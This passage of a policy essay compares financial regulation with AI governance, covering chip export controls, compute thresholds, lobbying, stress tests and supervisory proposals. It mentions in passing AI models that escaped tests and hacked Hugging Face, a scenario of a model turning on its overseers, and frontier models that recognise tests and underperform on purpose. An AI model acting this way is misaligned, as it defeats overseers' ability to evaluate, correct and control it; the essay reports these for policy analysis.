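A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip's computing power without bringing the chip to China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the buyer's office is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated this rule in May, after questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences (Quartz (2026)). The bureau would regard any such sales as breaches. Companies could reply that the law had become hard to follow, because the bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of rules issued that January, and had not replaced them.

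Renting access to chips abroad was a wider gap in the rules. In its 2023 revision, BIS already cited reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and it asked cloud providers how it should respond. It adopted a specific control on remote access three years later, on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the control is meant to prevent companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

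The new control has a threshold of its own. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with chips whose scores add up to more than 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 chips of the H100 or H200 type

An operator could try to stay below that number by splitting a customer's work between sites, so the rule counts linked data centres together. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody knows yet how operators will respond. The rule also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

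A week after the rule took effect, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Such a sale could be legal, depending on its date, the buyer's ownership and whether the seller had a licence.

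Other cases are about breaking the law. In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and smuggle goods. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and aimed to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). In the same case, prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, who denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). In a separate case, federal authorities accuse the owner of a California technology company of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

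The alleged Super Micro scheme was about as large as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in their best-documented quarter, though the scheme ran for much longer than a quarter. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators catch, so they don't show how much of the trade is illegal. They suggest that the rule was restrictive enough to make smuggling profitable. Banks seldom had to break the law to reduce a capital requirement, because they could usually find a legal way to do it.

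### Computing thresholds in AI laws

AI safety laws also depend on a technical measure, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Developers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations = 6 × parameters × word-pieces in the training text

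Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each word-piece, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, therefore needs:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's compute threshold but only a little over a third of California's.

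Better training methods can produce a similar model with much less computing. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word-piece. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion word-pieces:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported that its model matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 on most of its tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. That amount is well below the EU's threshold, while Llama's is above it. DeepSeek may not have been trying to avoid the law, since the EU's duties had not started and a company short of good chips had good reason to economise. Whatever the motive, the threshold leaves out a model that appears to be as capable as one it covers. This differs from a bank staying below a size threshold, because a smaller bank does less damage if it fails.

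A company can also start from an existing model. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and another uses 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. Neither has used 10²⁶ operations itself, but SB 53 adds the original training to later changes. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the improved model is covered. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computing. For the 400-billion-parameter example, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that used slightly less could improve the model considerably without taking on a provider's duties, although the original developer would keep its own.

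Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to measure. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their computing costs exceeded $5 million.

Legislators have tried to keep the thresholds from going out of date. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk based on its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. California requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act on the department's advice. In principle these powers address the problem, but officials have to notice a capable small model before they can act.

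We don't yet know whether developers will deliberately train models to stay just below a threshold, as some banks kept their assets just below $10 billion. This would be hard to detect because many leading companies no longer publish how much computing they use. At least one AI threshold disappeared before anyone could study its effects. In January 2025 BIS began controlling exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in November 2026 it removed the control.

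### Models that companies keep for their own use

The reach of an AI law also depends on whether it covers models before release. OpenAI's models had not been released when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a law that applied only to products on the market would not have covered them.

SB 53 partly covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. But they have to publish a report on a particular model only when they release it. According to Roll Call, the federal draft of June 2026 would also have required frameworks to cover internal use.

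The EU's position is less clear. Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. Its preamble also exempts models used purely for internal processes, with some conditions, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself. A company that kept its best model entirely in-house could therefore argue that the Act did not apply, and the Commission could argue that it did.

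OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the hack, it asked California to close part of this gap by having the law require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI had already added such safeguards, at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

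This was still lobbying, although for a stricter rule. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, predicted that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford the same safeguards, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. That would require the state to extend the duties to smaller companies, since SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, but these motives don't show whether the proposal is a good one.

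### Europe's code and a complaint in California

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind every company above the Act's threshold. By the start of August more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

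Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusing is not a breach, because a company can show in other ways that it complies, though the Commission said it might ask companies that don't sign for more information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but it commits a company to a published standard, and most of the leading American developers signed before the Commission could fine anyone.

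In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had put this model in that category. The Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

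OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found that ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. The allegation remained unproven, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

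The dispute resembles the problem with banks' internal models, because OpenAI wrote the standard, interpreted it and ran the tests. But German supervisors had approved the banks' models before the banks could use them, while SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a framework. The law did provide a public document that outsiders could compare with the company's conduct.

### Money for and against overriding state laws

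Companies that dislike a state's AI law can ask Congress to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The next month AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours a single national standard. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An affiliated organisation announced a $10 million campaign for a national law, and the committees opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

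The industry did not all take the same side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for Massachusetts advertisements urging Representative Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, later said her draft would turn the minimum states now set into a federal maximum. Trahan's office had said in a document released with the draft that federal standards would replace the states' frontier safety laws and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

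These sums are an imperfect measure of lobbying, because companies' disclosures of spending on lobbying Congress cover many subjects at once, and election committees don't have to campaign on the issue their donors care about. A single national standard could also reduce companies' costs without making anyone less safe, if it were as strict as the state laws it replaced. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws, and Smith expected the differing state laws to survive the change of control in Congress.

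## How far evidence from finance applies to AI

Finance is a good guide to AI only if politicians face similar incentives in both fields and regulators have comparable powers and information. AI disasters would also need to be frequent and visible enough to prompt laws, and society would have to recover from the first one to pass them. The political incentives are fairly similar, but the other conditions hold much less well.

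### Political incentives

Legislators have as little to gain from a costly AI safety rule as from a costly bank rule, because its success would be just as hard to see. Users and investors also gain from an AI boom, much as borrowers and shareholders gain from a lending boom, so companies aren't the only ones who want governments to wait.

Public opinion may do more to get AI rules passed before a disaster than it did in finance. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress. Senior people at AI companies have also warned of catastrophe for years, whereas few bankers before 2008 said their own products could wreck the economy. But voters can support a rule without caring much about it, and AI was rarely the main issue in the November 2026 election.

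Rivalry between countries can help or hinder regulation. American officials responded to Japanese banks' lower capital by pressing for an agreement that covered both countries. In AI, fear of falling behind China has more often been an argument for lighter rules. Another obstacle, the law professor Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, is that governments disagree about how digital rules should balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, whereas financial supervisors after 2008 at least shared the goal of stability. This disagreement is less of a problem for rules on frontier AI, because no government wants AI systems to escape control or terrorists to have biological weapons.

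### How often disasters happen and who recognises them

Romano counted three American banking crises between 1927 and 2010, so a legislator with a long career had a good chance of experiencing one in office. Frontier AI has not had a disaster yet. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes that banks and their regulators can build risk models from data on past crises, but that no such data exist for AI.

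A few calm years are weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chance of a disaster is the same every year, and we rule out any value that would make the calm we have seen less than 5% likely. The highest yearly chance we can't rule out is:

- After 3 calm years: 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%
- After 30 calm years: 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Three years without a disaster therefore rule out only a very high risk. Even the second figure would be too reassuring for AI, because the risk is unlikely to stay constant as models become more capable.

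A bank failure is also easier to recognise than many AI failures. Depositors queue for their money, regulators close the bank on a known date, and accountants can estimate the loss. If an AI system contributed to deaths in hospitals, investigators might need months to find out, as in Elmore's example. Officials could trace the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 to victims' poor security as well as to AI.

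The contrast has exceptions. Paech notes that before 2008, regulators could see almost none of about $60 trillion in bank-like business. And some AI incidents are easy to attribute, since a developer's records can show each action a model took. But the public learned about the Hugging Face hack in detail because OpenAI disclosed it. If a company kept quiet about an incident, legislators might not know it had happened.

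If AI disasters are rare or hard to attribute, governments will have fewer occasions to make rules in response. That makes it riskier to wait for a disaster, even if politicians would respond to one as they have to financial crises.

### Recovering from the first disaster

The United States survived the bank failures of the early 1930s and then created deposit insurance. Governments have repeatedly limited banking crises after they began, because a central bank can lend almost unlimited amounts of its own currency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points out that nothing similar exists for an AI system that has spread beyond its developer's control. Nobody can recall an engineered virus that is already infecting people, or a model's parameters after thousands of people have downloaded them.

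Financial regulators also had to learn from more than one failure. Basel I left out losses from rising interest rates, Basel II did little about liquidity, and Silicon Valley Bank failed under the rules that followed. If governments needed three AI disasters to write an adequate rule, and humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from each, the chance of recovering from all three would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

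The best reply is that regulators may learn enough from smaller incidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of a reactor's core, but of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Regulators then required changes including better training for operators, at least two government inspectors at every site and plans to evacuate people within ten miles (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The accident was a near miss by the definitions used here, and it led to serious rules. People who expect a "Three Mile Island for AI" are therefore hoping for a near miss, not a disaster.

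Whether small incidents would teach governments in time depends on how common they are and how well governments respond. Suppose small incidents happen at random *s* times a year on average, and irreversible disasters *c* times. If a fraction *r* of the small incidents leads to a rule that would prevent the disaster, the chance that the rule comes first is:

*s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + *c*)

With 20 small incidents for every irreversible disaster, this gives:

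- Half of them lead to an adequate rule: 10 ÷ 11 = 91%
- One in ten does: 2 ÷ 3 = 67%
- One in fifty does: 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 29%

Nobody knows how often governments learn from early warnings, but the record suggests that they often fail to. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, other nuclear plants had suffered similar malfunctions, but according to Walker and Wellock, nobody had collected the information and passed it on. Congress loosened the rules on derivatives after the hedge fund LTCM nearly collapsed, and it has passed no law in response to the AI incidents of 2026.

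Small incidents also have to resemble the disaster they warn of. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a model quietly gains abilities and influence, then turns against its overseers when their control weakens. Such a model might give no useful warning. But the models that broke out of tests in 2026 did so openly enough for people to notice, before any model had caused a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the problem will appear first in less capable systems, though it doesn't apply to a future model that is better at hiding what it does.

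On balance, the biggest difference between finance and AI is that the worst harms from AI would be irreversible. This doesn't show that governments will act early, but it makes acting late much more dangerous. A country could still recover from less severe harms, such as an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, as it could from a banking crisis.

### Legal powers and information

Spain's central bank could act early because it already had authority over banks' accounts. The European Commission now has similar authority over general-purpose models, but federal regulators in the United States do not. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes that companies report dangers to the Bureau of Industry and Security, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, as its technical adviser. Neither agency can currently require companies to report AI incidents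 or punish those that don't. Most early federal rules would therefore need a new law, which makes them harder to adopt than Spain's.

Regulators also know less about AI companies than about banks. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an examiner who finds a missing loan knows that something else in the accounts is wrong. There is no similar equation for checking a model's abilities. Two laboratories can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one found a better way to prompt it. Thomas adds that much of the relevant knowledge is secret or exists only in the heads of a company's staff, and that government pay makes it hard to hire those staff.

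The small number of frontier AI developers makes them easier to supervise. FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, has more than 3,000 member firms. A similar body for frontier AI might have a dozen, few enough that a regulator could station staff at each one.

Speed may matter even more than numbers. Basel III's thirty-day liquidity rule gives governments time to decide how to handle a failing bank, but according to INSEAD Knowledge, a serious AI emergency would require a response within one day. The run on Silicon Valley Bank suggests that thirty days may be optimistic even for banks.

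### Four other fields

Regulation in fields other than finance also has a reputation for coming late. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

**US drug law.** In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing the solvent, which was poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. According to FDA's *Part II*, a bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, although officials had publicised products that blinded or killed their users. The 1938 act then required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. The trigger for the 1962 reform was mostly a disaster abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, including 17 in the United States,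 where a government reviewer had refused to approve it. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Senator Estes Kefauver used the news to revive a bill that had lost momentum. Congress then voted unanimously to require proof that drugs worked as well as that they were safe.

The United States had licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants before it had a commercial plant. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but its purpose was to protect military secrets, and it gave the government a near monopoly on the technology. In 1954 Congress let companies build reactors, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one of them called a "nuclear power race". Companies needed one licence to build a plant and another to run it. The rules were not always strict, because the same agency had to promote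 nuclear power and make it safe.

Britain began to regulate human embryo research after public unease over the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body. In 1984 a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing body and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. In early 1985 a bill to ban all human embryo research won a vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but it ran out of time. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* describes how medical bodies then set up voluntary licensing and researchers lobbied against the ban. Parliament adopted the licensing system in 1990.

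The treaty to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, was anticipatory. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. At that point scientists had not firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, and the hole had not done large, widely recognised harm to people.

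### Why some fields got rules early

| Rule | Trigger | Business the rule threatened | Reason for the industry or researchers to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety, 1938 | Disaster | Large | Few before the deaths |
| US drug effectiveness, 1962 | Disaster abroad | Large | Few before the scandal |
| US nuclear licensing, 1954 | Foreign rivalry | None yet | Permission to enter the field |
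| British embryo licensing, 1990 | Public unease | Small | Protection from a ban |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Forecast and ozone hole | Small part of large companies' sales | The same limits for foreign rivals |

The early rules either came before a large business existed or gave the people they regulated something they wanted. British researchers preferred a licence to a ban, and the 14-day limit did little to restrict their work at first. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that when American advisers proposed the same limit in 1979, it was still hard to keep embryos alive in a laboratory and 14 days seemed more than enough. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, began to support international limits in 1986, partly because American limits alone would have favoured its foreign competitors. American banks wanted Basel I for a similar reason.

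Drug companies, by contrast, already had large sales to protect, and a duty to test every product threatened most of their business. Disasters overcame their resistance to rules that had already been proposed. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that by 1937 most of the arguments over the drug bill had been settled and only Congress was holding it up.

A few well-known cases can't show how often early rules succeed, but these suggest that the best chance to adopt AI rules early and easily may be passing. Frontier AI was a small business in 2021, when the European Commission proposed its law, and is a very large one now. Companies still have reasons to accept some rules, including getting a single national standard and having their rivals face the same duties. These reasons are probably strongest for duties that cost established companies little, such as publishing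 a safety framework, and weakest for a power to stop a release.

### Broad lessons for digital regulation

Several proposals for AI copy what regulators built after 2008. The broadest is in Paech and Cohen's *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD that compares finance with the digital economy as a whole. In Paech's summary, regulators should require information before they need it, have the power to act on forecasts, and treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever companies call them. Governments should also prepare for emergencies and pay for skilled supervisors.

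Spain's provisions support giving regulators power to act on forecasts, and the conduits show why rules should depend on an activity's risk rather than its legal form. But legal authority is not enough, since the Federal Reserve neglected to use its powers over mortgages. According to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), the paper's eighteen case studies cover the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance. They can therefore show what went wrong more easily than how often early action works.

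Paech also contrasts the improvised response to Lehman Brothers with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which relied on prepared procedures. This is a fair argument for planning, but the government still had to improvise with SVB, guaranteeing deposits above the legal insurance limit over a single weekend.

### Early warning across AI companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* applies the comparison with finance to AI models that companies use internally. It proposes that company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities or security breaches to a central coordinator, which would pass the reports to specialists. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company could see, such as one trick that defeated several companies' safeguards. Evidence from finance strongly supports looking for such patterns, because many banks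 held the same kind of mortgage security before 2008, and a supervisor who checked each bank separately could miss the shared danger.

The proposal would also require stronger safeguards for models with a higher "effective compute-at-risk":

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing used in training, *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many people and systems it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. Suppose a careful assessor and an optimistic company score the same model:

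- Assessor: 10²⁶ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10²⁵
- Company: 10²⁶ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 × 10²⁵

Two modest differences in judgement cut the score by 40%. German banks' default estimates also tended to be too low, even though those banks had records of past defaults. To guard against this, the proposal includes standard scoring tables, outside audits and disclosure of both scores, much as Basel's output floor limits banks' own models.

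The scale can also miss an increase in risk shared by all companies, because *A* and *R* compare each model with the most independent and most widely used models so far. If every company's models became more independent at the same rate, *A* would stay the same for all of them.

Under one proposal, safeguards would tighten when AI abilities advanced unusually fast, but a coordinator would make the final decision. The countercyclical capital buffer also leaves the decision to officials, and the Federal Reserve did not use it before the pandemic. Spain's automatic formula is a better model because officials may be reluctant to act during a boom.

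### Stress tests

In 2009 the Federal Reserve ran stress tests on 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise capital. It published the results, which helped restore confidence. An AI regulator could similarly test whether a company would notice that a model had been stolen, or stop a model that was copying itself to other computers.

The earlier tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a warning about tests that are public and not kept up to date. Their regulator published its model in full and did not update it with newer data. Both companies passed, but the government later had to put about $190 billion into them. Until its recent reforms, the Federal Reserve kept parts of its own models secret so that banks could not design their business around them.

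Keeping stress tests secret may not be enough to make them reliable for AI. A portfolio of loans behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites evidence that some frontier models recognise tests and deliberately underperform. Stress tests are therefore more promising as a way to check a company's security and emergency plans than as proof that a model is safe.

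### Capital held against AI risk

Some people want to require AI companies to hold capital in proportion to the danger of their models, which would give the companies a financial reason to make their models safer. The evidence on Basel's leverage ratio suggests that extra capital can make banks safer overall.

This works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

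- Expected damage: 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Owners' expected loss: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year
- Owners' expected loss with $20 billion more capital: 0.1% × $120 billion = $120 million a year

The extra capital raises the owners' share of the expected damage from 10% to only 12%. Banks fund themselves mostly with other people's money, so a capital requirement can change their incentives a great deal. But leading AI developers have raised much of their money from shareholders, who already stand to lose it. No amount of capital can compensate people for an irreversible disaster. Regulators would also have to set risk weights without the default records that banks have, which would leave even more room for optimistic estimates.

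Capital could still help pay for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that cost customers a few billion dollars. Insurance has similar limits. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers, even as a pool, offer policies of only $500 million, and the government provides another layer of cover for larger accidents.

### Industry rules under a public supervisor

Thomas proposes that Congress require frontier developers to join a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. Members would pay for the staff and share the board with independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say over the rules. For example, if a model did well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. The organisation could suspend a model released without those tests.

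Kane's work on avoidance is the best financial argument for this design, because small updates to FINRA's rules can take effect at once, before the Securities and Exchange Commission finishes reviewing them. Compulsory membership would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by testing less than its rivals. Voluntary schemes can't do this, and the OECD's *Regulating for the future* gives the example of X, which withdrew from a voluntary European code.

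The Office of Thrift Supervision courted the firms that funded it. A single compulsory body for AI companies would not have to compete for members, but a dozen powerful companies that paid its budget could still influence it. FINRA and its predecessor have also missed serious misconduct. In the 1990s Nasdaq dealers kept their profit margins high by avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, and Bernie Madoff ran a vast fraud for years.

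Thomas argues that because there would be so few members, a supervisor could watch each AI company far more closely than FINRA can watch a broker. That is plausible if the supervising agency has its own technical staff. An agency that depended on the companies to explain their models would have little basis for rejecting the rules those companies wrote.
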